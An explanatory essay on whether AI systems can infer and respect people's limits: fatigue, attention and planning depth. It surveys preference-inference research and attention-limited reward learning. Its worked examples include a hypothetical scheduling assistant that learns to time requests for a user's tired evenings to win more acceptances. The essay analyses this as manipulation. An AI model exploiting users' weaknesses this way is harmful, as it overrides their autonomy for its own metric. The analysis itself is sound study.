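# Can AI systems that influence people model and respect the limits of those people's capacity?

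## What it means to model and respect a person's limits

AI systems influence people when they recommend videos, send reminders, give advice, argue for conclusions or ask for approval. People have limits. They get tired, stop paying attention and plan only a few steps ahead, and some are easier to sway than others. Machine learning, psychology, philosophy and law each study part of the question of whether a system can detect these limits and whether it will then respect or exploit them.

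### A request at ten in the evening

Suppose a software assistant fills shifts for a small team. At ten in the evening, a Saturday shift opens up, and the assistant could ask Maya to take it. If Maya is tired, she might agree just to be done with the question and regret it in the morning. The assistant can send the request now or wait until breakfast.

Maya's tiredness is a capacity limit, a bound on what a person can do or withstand at a given time. Scarce attention, short planning and susceptibility are also capacity limits. Susceptibility is how easily others can change a person's beliefs or choices by means that bypass the person's own judgement. Healthy adults have such limits too. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes vulnerability as a gradient on which all users fall, and notes that a crisis or a period of isolation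 can temporarily move someone along it.

Tiredness is also a hidden state, meaning that it affects a person's behaviour but the system cannot observe it directly. The assistant has to infer it from the time of day, the speed of Maya's replies and her past answers. A system's user model is whatever it represents about a person in order to predict or influence their behaviour. It may be a single number, such as the probability that Maya is tired, or something much more detailed. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), a design for personalised chatbots, uses two linked probability models. The first gives the probability that a user in a certain state will say a certain thing, which lets the system infer the user's state from their words. The second gives the probability that the user moves from one state to another, depending on what the system has just done. The second model matters for Maya because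 a third reminder at ten o'clock can itself tire her.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar hidden variable to influence a person. Their agent cooks soup with a human partner in a video game and treats the partner's strategy as a hidden state that shifts in response to the agent. In one example, the agent blocks the way to an ingredient for so long that the partner avoids that ingredient for the rest of the game, even once the way is clear. They aimed to help people play better, but the mathematics does not require the new habit to suit the partner.

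Two more terms separate what Maya wants from what she does. A reward function is a numerical description of what someone wants, or of what training pushes a system to maximise. Maya's reward function would rank a free Saturday against the extra pay, while the assistant's might count filled shifts. The planner is the process, including its limits and biases, that turns what a person wants into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Fatigue usually belongs to the planner, because a tired Maya still wants what she wanted at noon but is worse at acting on it.

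### Cannot, does not want to, does not know

Suppose Maya accepts the shift. She may want it (a preference), be too worn out to weigh it up or argue (a limit), or wrongly think that nobody else is free (a false belief). The assistant receives the same "yes" in each case, but to be considerate it should take a preference at face value, give a worn-out person the chance to reconsider after a night's sleep, and give a misinformed person the facts.

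Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tested how people handle this ambiguity. They showed 31 subjects a map on which someone walks towards a vegetarian café but ends up eating at a donut shop he passes, and asked them to explain the route. Some wrote that he did not know about a closer donut shop, others that he liked this one better, and others that he gave in to temptation. The researchers' program, which infers preferences, beliefs and weakness for immediate rewards together, ranked the same kinds of explanation highest.

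Subjects rated temptation less plausible than the other two explanations, for a reason that also applies to Maya: a single observation rarely justifies so specific a story. Temptation explains the walk only if the person prefers the café to the donuts, but not strongly enough to resist them. In a separate experiment, subjects first saw the walker choose the café on two earlier occasions, and they then rated temptation the most plausible explanation. A history therefore helps, but assumptions are still needed. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour fits any reward function if the planner can be chosen freely.

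Psychologists also disagree about when a tired person cannot go on and when they do not want to. *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue* sets out two theories of why performance drops after long mental effort. Either finite mental resources run down, or the person loses the desire to go on, which would make a tired refusal look rather like a preference. *An experimental study on the effect of symptom expectations on mental fatigue* distinguishes the feeling of fatigue from the decision to stop, which also depends on the expected reward, so people who report a lot of fatigue may continue if they have enough reason to. The assistant therefore could not tell from even a perfect measure of fatigue whether Maya's "yes" was her own, and what she says about it at breakfast would probably be better evidence.

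### What one "yes" reveals

Some invented numbers show how little the assistant learns from a single answer. Maya is tired on 30% of evenings. She accepts 80% of requests when tired and 60% when rested. Over 100 evenings with one request each, she accepts 24 times while tired (0.8 × 30) and 42 times while rested (0.6 × 70). Of her 66 acceptances, 24 come from a tired person, so

P(tired | accepts) = 24 / 66 ≈ 0.36.

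One acceptance has raised the assistant's probability that Maya is tired from 0.30 to 0.36. A refusal would have lowered it to 6 / 34, or about 0.18. If the assistant kept asking on the same evening, and Maya's answers depended only on whether she was tired, each "yes" would multiply the odds of tiredness by 0.8 / 0.6, or four thirds. It would take three acceptances to push the probability just past one half and eleven to push it past 0.9, and that many requests in one evening would themselves tire her.

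Now suppose the assistant gets better evidence, perhaps from a sleep tracker, and can tell exactly which evenings Maya is rested and which she is tired, but its reward function counts only acceptances. Maya accepts 66 of 100 requests if they are spread evenly over all evenings, 60 if they are made only on rested evenings, and 80 if they are made only on tired evenings. The assistant therefore earns the most reward by asking when Maya is tired, and the improved user model has made things worse for her.

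A change of objective reverses this. Let the assistant lose c points for every request that reaches Maya when she is tired, and let p be its estimate that she is tired tonight. The expected value of asking is then

0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) − cp = 0.6 + (0.2 − c)p.

When c is zero, the value of asking rises with p, so the assistant tends to ask on evenings when she seems most tired. When c is above 0.2, the value falls with p, so the assistant uses the same estimate to favor evenings when she seems rested.

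However, a small penalty changes only the timing of requests. An assistant that can ask every evening still gains by asking someone it knows is tired, unless c is above 0.8. If it has no evidence about tonight and must use the base rate of 0.30, it gains by asking unless c is above 2.2. A protective objective therefore does much less good when the estimate it relies on is poor.

The invented acceptance rates run in a plausible direction for some requests and the wrong direction for others. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, review research on police questioning and report an experiment in which sleep-deprived people were five times more likely to sign a false confession. They call the experimental evidence preliminary. They think exhausted people comply partly to escape a tiring situation and partly because lost sleep impairs attention and reasoning.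 But Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, found that one night of lost sleep made people less willing to help others. Perhaps tired people tend to give whichever answer ends the matter soonest, whether that is yes or no.

A system can look considerate without respecting a person's limits, so its conduct can mislead anyone judging it. If Maya accepted only 40% of requests when tired, an assistant that decided when to ask based on her acceptance rate would leave her alone on tired evenings. It would start asking again once someone reworded the request so that agreeing took less effort than refusing.

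The assistant also cannot rely only on asking her how she feels. Krizan and Curran note that how sleepy people feel is an imperfect guide to how impaired they are, so people who have lost sleep have limited insight into how badly they are doing.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Influence, broadly, is any effect on what another person believes, wants or does. Telling Maya truthfully that the shift pays double is influence that few people would object to. Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually place it somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with common cases. Nagging, for example, is neither hidden nor deceptive, yet many people would call it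 manipulative.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 account of manipulation best fits the case of a tired person. He argues that a manipulator works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) takes a similar view of online manipulation but adds that the influence must be covert. Based on what the two accounts share, manipulation can be defined as influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making instead of giving reasons. By this definition, an assistant that times its requests for Maya's tired evenings is manipulating her, even if everything it tells her is true.

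One objection is that manipulation requires intent, and a scheduling program has none. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries many notifications and keeps whichever ones raise some target behaviour. It could settle on influences that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers would say the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead describes manipulation as influence without concern for whether it shows people any reasons, and a program that counts acceptances fits that description well. The label makes little difference to Maya, because she loses her Saturday either way.

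The value most often at stake here is autonomy, a person's ability to decide and act on reasons they would endorse on reflection. The same encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which often means being able to reflect on one's desires and stand by them. People who are autonomous in general can still lack autonomy in particular areas or at particular times. Addicted smokers may lack control only over smoking, and Maya can run her own life well and still agree to things at ten o'clock that she would refuse at noon. Asking her at breakfast whether she stands by what she agreed to is a natural test of her autonomy, but an imperfect one. Critics of theories that rely on reflection point out that outside influence can distort a person's later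 reflection as well as the original choice.

Protecting Maya risks paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The encyclopedia's *Paternalism* adds that the interference happens without the person's consent. If Maya has told the assistant to hold all requests after nine, holding them is not paternalism. The assistant would come closer to paternalism if it guessed that she was tired and gave a well-paid shift to someone else without telling her. People have long disagreed about when such interference is justified. One reason for caution is that, by the arithmetic above, an assistant that cancelled every late acceptance on suspicion of fatigue would overrule a rested person 64% of the time.

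### Three questions for any such system

Maya's case suggests three questions to ask about any system that acts on people. Can the system represent a person's limits? Does its objective favor respecting them? And can an outsider check both of these?

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) explicitly models a limit on human capacity. It covers programs that divide classification work between an AI model and a human expert, and it represents the expert's accuracy as a curve that rises during a short warm-up and then falls as the expert handles more cases. However, the expert is simulated and the curve leaves out short-term recovery, so it is not yet clear how well it describes a real person late in a shift.

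In that system fatigue matters because tired experts make mistakes. Scoring a system on accuracy therefore creates some incentive to spare them, but only where a tired person's mistakes lower the score. Maya's regret doesn't count against her assistant. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), a design study with people who work in the technology industry, two participants each sketched a home assistant with a different aim. It switches itself off when it infers that someone needs quiet, which would make it look worse to a firm that judged it by hours of use.

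It is difficult to check from outside whether a system takes a user's tiredness into account, because neither the tiredness nor the system's model of the user is visible. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, form such user models without being programmed to. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a way to read and change a language model's beliefs about its user from its internal activity. When the researchers changed the intent the model had inferred but kept the request the same, this changed whether the model refused. An inspector could use a similar tool to find out whether an estimate of tiredness affects what a system does, but would need access to the model's internals.

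*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on privacy that needs only the agent's ordinary interface. The attacker looks for choices the agent made that the user's request left open, guesses what stored information about the user could explain them, and sends further requests to test each guess. An auditor could use the same method.

Neither method shows what happens to people over months. The Centre for Future Generations argues that only social media platforms hold the detailed, long-term records that could settle whether a design harms particular users. Checking the assistant would take less data. With a log of its requests and some independent record of Maya's sleep, an auditor could see whether the requests cluster on the evenings when she is tired.

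## Inferring how far people plan ahead from what they do

Systems rarely have independent evidence of a limit, such as a record of Maya's sleep. Most must infer both what people want and what limits them from behavior alone. Researchers have tried this in some detail for one limit, how far ahead people plan, partly because a game or a maze lets them count the steps a good choice requires. Even in those settings, a person may choose poorly because they planned too few steps ahead or because they wanted something else, and their behavior can look the same in both cases.

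### What the Boltzmann model leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It needs an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, with a single parameter for how reliably they do so. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, write it as

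P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · R(s, a)).

Here R(s, a) is the value to the person of action a in situation s, and β is the person's reliability. When β is zero, people choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best option. If two options differ in value by Δ, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). This probability depends only on the product of β and Δ, so these choices cannot distinguish a weak preference that someone acts on reliably from a strong preference that someone acts on erratically.

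The formula also has no term for how hard an option is to find. Suppose Maya wants Saturday off, and her colleague Tom would take that shift if she worked his Sunday. She would prefer a chain of three swaps that frees her Saturday in exchange for working one Tuesday morning. She takes the chain 88% of the time when the assistant shows her both deals, but only 12% of the time when she has to work it out from the rota herself.

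The Boltzmann model gives Maya the same probability of picking the chain in both cases, because each deal is worth the same to her in both. If the assistant fits the model only to the cases where she had to find the chain, the fitted values rank Tom's Sunday above the Tuesday morning, since with any positive β the model predicts that people usually pick the better of two options. If it pools equal numbers of both cases, Maya picks the chain half the time, and the best fit is that she is indifferent between the deals. Either way, the assistant has mistaken the difficulty of finding the chain for a weak or reversed preference, and it may offer her more Sundays.

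Jacob and colleagues illustrate the same flaw with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent heads for the orange star when the route is easy to find and otherwise settles for the blue one, even though the best route is the same length in both mazes. Some versions of the model let β vary with the situation. Those versions would make Maya look more erratic when she plans for herself, but they could not explain why she usually ends up with the worse deal.

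### Adding biases one at a time

Evans and colleagues instead built particular human failings into their program for explaining the walk that ends at a donut shop. They give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats mistakes as random noise could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

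The program represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, because the $110 shrinks to $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (about $3.44 versus $3.23). Someone who discounts like this can set out for the vegetarian café intending to eat there, then change their mind when they reach the donut shop.

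The program considers many possible walkers, each with their own preferences, beliefs, discount rate and level of noise. Some do not foresee their own weakness, while others do and take a longer route to avoid passing the donuts. The program calculates how likely each would be to take the observed walks, and from this how likely each is to be the real walker.

In one test, a person ate at the donut shop on two of three outings and took the long way round to the café on the other. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts, because it could only treat the detour as noise. This shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one. However, the judges were almost evenly split, and because the person was fictional, there was no true preference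 to check either answer against. The program also cannot find a bias that its designers did not include.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with short planning more directly. Its simulated agents search for a plan until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, carry out what they have found, and then plan again. One such agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, but it uses its only key to get closer to the gem and becomes stuck. The observing program still infers which gem the agent was after, because a planner with a small budget would make this mistake.

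### A hidden budget for thinking

Jacob and colleagues developed this idea into the latent inference budget model, which treats the amount of planning as a hidden state. In the model, each person, or group of similar people, has a range of possible budgets, some more likely than others. At each move the person draws a budget, searches ahead until it runs out, and picks an action based on what the search has found.

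Since the program cannot observe the budget, it adds up over all the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) · P(a | s, R, b),

where the sum runs over every budget b. The program then adjusts the reward function R and each person's distribution of budgets together, until the observed actions are as probable as it can make them. This would be slow if each budget needed a separate search. Jacob and colleagues therefore use only searches that can stop at any moment and still return an answer. A single run up to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones on the way, so the whole sum takes no longer than the longest search.

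A search that stops after one swap finds Maya only Tom's Sunday, while a search three swaps deep also finds the chain. If she searches that deeply about one time in seven, the model reproduces both the 88% and the 12% with a single set of preferences. An assistant using this model could conclude that she would like to see the longer swaps.

The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the program had to recover both these budgets and the values of the exits. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's fitted β did not differ significantly between agents that looked one step ahead and agents that looked twenty. These were ideal conditions for the program, because it assumed exactly the kind of search that the agents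 used. Jacob and colleagues attributed its remaining errors to the values it had inferred for the exits, which were harder to recover than the budgets.

Gains were much smaller with real people. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours for a listener to pick out, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. The inferred budgets were sensible, in that the weakest players seemed to use words literally and stronger ones sometimes thought about the listener. But the predictions were hardly better than those of a Boltzmann version when players were grouped by skill (84.0% against 83.9%), and slightly worse when games were grouped by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

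In chess, the budget is the number of steps a program takes to extend its tree of possible continuations before choosing a move. Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about 6 million moves from human games to judge positions and suggest likely moves. They then used about 75,000 further moves to fit budgets for groups of players. The budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with about 43.8% for the main alternative and 42.1% for imitation without search. The main alternative was an existing method, not a Boltzmann model. It fixes the length of the search and varies how much the search relies on the network's first suggestions.

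The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The rise with time is the best evidence that the model captures something like thinking, since a player with ten minutes can think for longer than a player with one. The rise with the opponent's rating is harder to interpret, because chess players usually play opponents of similar strength. A larger budget mostly makes the program play better, so the estimate may also reflect other sources of good play, such as memory for familiar positions.

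Jacob and colleagues suggest that someone who knew an agent's budget could help it with a well-placed hint, and they also mention predicting an opponent's moves to win. Knowing the budget would serve both purposes. For example, if a player looks only three moves ahead, a coach can point out what happens on the fourth, and an opponent can set a trap there.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The maze results might suggest that, with enough data, a program could always work out both what people want and how they plan. The theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann mentioned earlier rules this out if behaviour is the only evidence. In symbols, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

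p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always returns π.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. By this theorem, a person's reward function is not identifiable from behaviour when the planner is unknown. More observation would not help, since the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Some are harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves all choices unchanged. Others disappear once researchers have watched a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

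Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour favours explanations nobody would accept. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They describe three of these unacceptable pairs, which they call degenerate.

Leo, for example, watches videos on his phone past midnight most nights and is tired at work the next day. Most people would say that he wants to sleep and is bad at stopping. The table lists this reading with the degenerate pairs, and all four predict exactly the same behaviour.

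| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Weak at stopping | Sleep is worth more than another video | He wants to sleep but fails to put the phone down |
| Indifferent: produces Leo's behaviour whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | He wants nothing at all and just scrolls |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Leo does, 0 for anything else | Every extra video is exactly what he wants |
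| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Leo does, 0 for anything else | He hates every video and always does what he hates most |

Any planner and reward function that fit Leo must together contain enough information to generate his behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each degenerate pair is that program plus a line or two, which makes it nearly as short as a pair can be.

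Armstrong and Mindermann also show that flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and makes the description almost no longer. The sensible reading of Leo's behaviour is that he wants sleep and pursues it imperfectly. The flipped reading is that he wants to be exhausted but is so bad at pursuing it that he often gets some sleep. A phone designed to help Leo get what he wants would keep him up all night if it relied on the flipped reading.

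They also argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which parts of a person's behaviour are errors and how large each error is. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay, and it seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is only a conjecture, and it can be challenged, because a sensible pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If brains contain something like wants and plans, the shortest program for Leo might contain them too. Similar reasoning would cast doubt on physics, since a "law" that merely lists every event fits the evidence as well as a real one does. This objection has some force against the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the flipped pair, which differs in length from the sensible pair by a few characters at most. Which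 of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

Choosing the wrong one of these pairs can leave a person much worse off. Regret is the difference between what a person could have got and what they actually get, measured by their true reward function. Drawing on work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

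Suppose Leo's phone can either keep playing videos or switch itself off at midnight, with no information about which he wants. The right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1, so a wrong choice loses him 2 compared with the right one. If the phone always keeps playing, he loses 2 if he wants to sleep. If it tosses a coin, he loses 1 on average whichever he wants. No rule can guarantee a smaller average loss without assuming something about Leo. This bound covers every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones, so it does not predict how badly a real phone would do.

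### How the mazes and the chess games avoid the problem

The theorem applies when both the planner and the reward function are unknown. Jacob and colleagues add information that cannot be inferred from behaviour, according to the theorem. In chess, they assume that players want to win, so they can read a bad move as a sign of limited search. In the mazes, they do not know the value of the exits, but they wrote the planner themselves, so they know its form and lack only the length of its search.

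These assumptions are reasonable, but they can fail. A father who lets his daughter win at chess makes moves that suggest he barely plans ahead. The budget model can't represent wanting to lose, so it would rate him as a poor planner. This hardly matters for a chess program, because few people play to lose. It matters much more for Leo, because his goal is in dispute. He might have small children and no other hour of the day to himself, in which case the late videos are partly what he wants.

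### Assumptions, learned biases and other evidence

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) offer a general framework in which researchers assume some features of a decision-maker and learn the others. They point out that researchers need not assume perfect rationality.

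In Leo's case, we could assume that people seldom want to be exhausted at work, which rules out the flipped reading. We could also assume that people want mostly the same things at one in the morning as they did at noon, which counts against the greedy reading. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second would lead to the wrong conclusion about Leo if he values his only free hour.

Wrong assumptions about how a person plans can lead a program to harm them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work. If a program instead assumed that the student overvalued immediate pleasures, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student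 could enjoy writing it again.

The output may not reveal that a method has assumed the wrong model of how a person makes decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a method still returns a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

If an observer is right about a person's bias, though, the bias can even help reveal what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who could walk past a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for their favourite, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from them.

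Language models might get normative assumptions from their training text, where people often explain one another's behaviour. A chatbot told about Leo would probably suggest that he has trouble stopping, even though nobody programmed it to interpret his behaviour that way. It would presumably also learn the disagreements in that text. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people's judgements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. The chatbot's explanation of Leo's behaviour may therefore be a common one and still be wrong for him.

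Another reply is to learn the biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some planned only a short way ahead, others were too confident or too cautious, and others discounted future rewards hyperbolically. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each kind of simulated person turned rewards into actions.

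Shah and colleagues still needed assumptions to get past the theorem. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but this alone does not rule out the flipped pair. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the rewards are known for some tasks. Learning the planner then sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, this benefit was much smaller than the loss from planning with a neural network, which was less accurate than an exact algorithm.

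Better networks may have since reduced that loss, but they would not remove the need for assumptions. To apply the method to Leo, a system might watch him play a game where the score shows what he is trying to do, learn how far he looks ahead, and use the result to interpret his evenings. That works only if he plans his bedtime the same way he plans his moves in the game, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

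A third possibility is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident manner, that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, anyone could read her code to see whether she calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But even this assumes that the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has comparable code for a human brain.

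Asking Leo in the morning would help, as with Maya, but his answer is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. A planner that makes him watch videos can also make him say that he regrets them. If he sets his phone to lock at eleven, this is stronger evidence, like the detour to the café, because he gives something up to do it. But if he overrides the lock at ten past, someone still has to decide that setting the lock reflects what he wants better than overriding it does. I expect most people would agree, but their agreement would rest on a normative assumption. We have to make the same choice before we can judge that a system has overridden his preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann define by how badly his behaviour then serves his reward function.

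### Estimating attention and foresight on the road

Work since 2025 has moved from mazes to traffic, though it usually treats one half of the problem as known. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume they know what a driver wants and infer what the driver overlooks. Their simulated drivers plan with a picture of the road that leaves out some objects. Each driver weighs how useful an object is for planning against the effort of keeping it in mind, and has a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object.

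The program recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well from 125 short drives by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, but it did worse with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, so the bias rarely affects what they do. The most dangerous biases may therefore be among the hardest to detect, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect people from their limits.

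Banerjee and colleagues also tested a program that explains behaviour by an unusual preference instead of a limit. They simulated 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model in which the driver saw everything but might enjoy driving on ice. The best-fitting model was noisier than the simulated driver, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and largely avoided one of two icy patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. The theorem guarantees that some planner will fit any behaviour, but a narrow family of planners can fit visibly badly, and then researchers at least learn that their assumption was wrong.

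In a more realistic simulator with traffic recorded on real roads, the program needed only about 12 minutes of driving to estimate three attentional biases in drivers who were again simulated. If the method worked equally well on people, a car could estimate its driver's biases in a single trip.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function together with several policies that look different distances ahead, for example 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the pedestrian task. Another component estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The method can therefore represent a person who plans further ahead at some moments than at others, which a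 single planning budget for each person would miss.

A standard method assumes that people have unlimited foresight. Inferring how far they plan ahead instead raised prediction accuracy on new episodes from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for drivers. But a program that imitated people without modeling what they wanted or how they planned did even better, at about 69% and 79%. A system can therefore predict people well without separating their wants from their limits, so a company that needs only predictions has little reason to attempt that harder task.

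The separation also depends on Kim and colleagues' assumption that the same reward function applies at every planning depth. They divided the pedestrian task into ten combinations of road position and distance from cars. The learned reward function favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often in six of them. In the fitted model, much of the waiting therefore comes from planning. This makes sense, since someone who looks ahead can see a car coming, but under a different assumption some of the waiting could have been attributed to preference.

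Kim and colleagues then compared the estimates with questionnaires. People whose inferred foresight varied less across situations reported more anxiety, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task performance. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when they came near another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment, but that measure of change was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model. The researchers say the estimates are not suitable for diagnosing or screening anyone.

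How far ahead a person plans can also change with practice and time of day. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier research on inferring preferences from imperfect choices, including work by Evans and colleagues, assumes a person's policy stays fixed. A budget fitted to Maya's first month with the rota would probably be too low by her sixth month, and one fitted to her mornings might be too high for ten in the evening.

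To test the method directly, Kim and colleagues propose putting the same person under time pressure to limit their planning, then checking whether the inferred planning depth falls. The person's goals should stay roughly the same, so a drop would suggest that the method tracks foresight. The chess data offer a weaker test because players often choose whether to play fast or slow games, and those who prefer fast games may differ in other ways.

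## People who rate or approve AI output with limited attention

Companies that train chatbots often cannot tell which of several answers is better, so they ask people to compare them and train on the results. These people have limited time and attention, and the better answer may not look better at a glance.

### From votes to scores

In the usual method, a person reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. A company collects many of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

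To turn votes into scores, the company has to assume something about how people vote. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, with the reliability parameter fixed at 1. Training adjusts the scores until the observed votes are as probable as possible. The formula is simpler in terms of log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B:

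log odds = r(A) − r(B).

If 73 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B, the log odds are about 1, so A should score 1 point more than B. If the votes split evenly, the two answers should score the same.

Suppose Nadia is near the end of a shift rating chatbot answers. She compares two answers about how much paracetamol to give a toddler. Both are fluent and friendly, but one gets the dose wrong in its fourth paragraph. If Nadia and her colleagues skim, their votes will split almost evenly, and the reward model will score the two answers as nearly equal.

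Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the formula:

log odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the true difference in value, which a rater would see after working through everything relevant. The multiplier β is how much attention the rater gives to this difference, and it can vary between comparisons. The default η is a bias unrelated to Δ, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer or the one on the left. The formula is a simplification inspired by the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only when it is worth the effort. In that theory, β is one divided by the effort needed to get information, so attention is low where checking is hard.

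If the true difference between the paracetamol answers is 4 and attention is 0.1, the log odds are 0.4 and about 60% of raters choose the correct dose. Raters who paid full attention (β = 1) would split the same way over two answers that differed by only 0.4. A 60% split can therefore occur because the answers are close in value or because the difference is hard to see, but under the Bradley–Terry model it always implies that they are close. A default of favouring longer answers can make matters worse. If the wrong answer is longer and length is worth 0.6, the log odds fall to −0.2 and about 55% of raters choose the wrong dose.

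### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uniformly low attention does little harm to a ranking because it shrinks every difference by the same factor, but uneven attention can change the order. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. A small number, ε, sets the overall level of attention.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds for the better answer | Votes for the better answer if ε = 0.4 |
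|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

Attention might vary like this if C were a copy of B with one garbled sentence. A rater who saw B and C side by side would easily spot the garbled sentence. A has a different layout, so to compare it with B or C, the rater would have to read both outputs in full.

The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce these votes. If A is ahead of B by ε and B is ahead of C by 5ε, then A should be ahead of C by 6ε, and the votes put it ahead by only ε. When votes are close to even, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares compromise. With C's score set to zero, and x and y as the scores of A and B, it minimises

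(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

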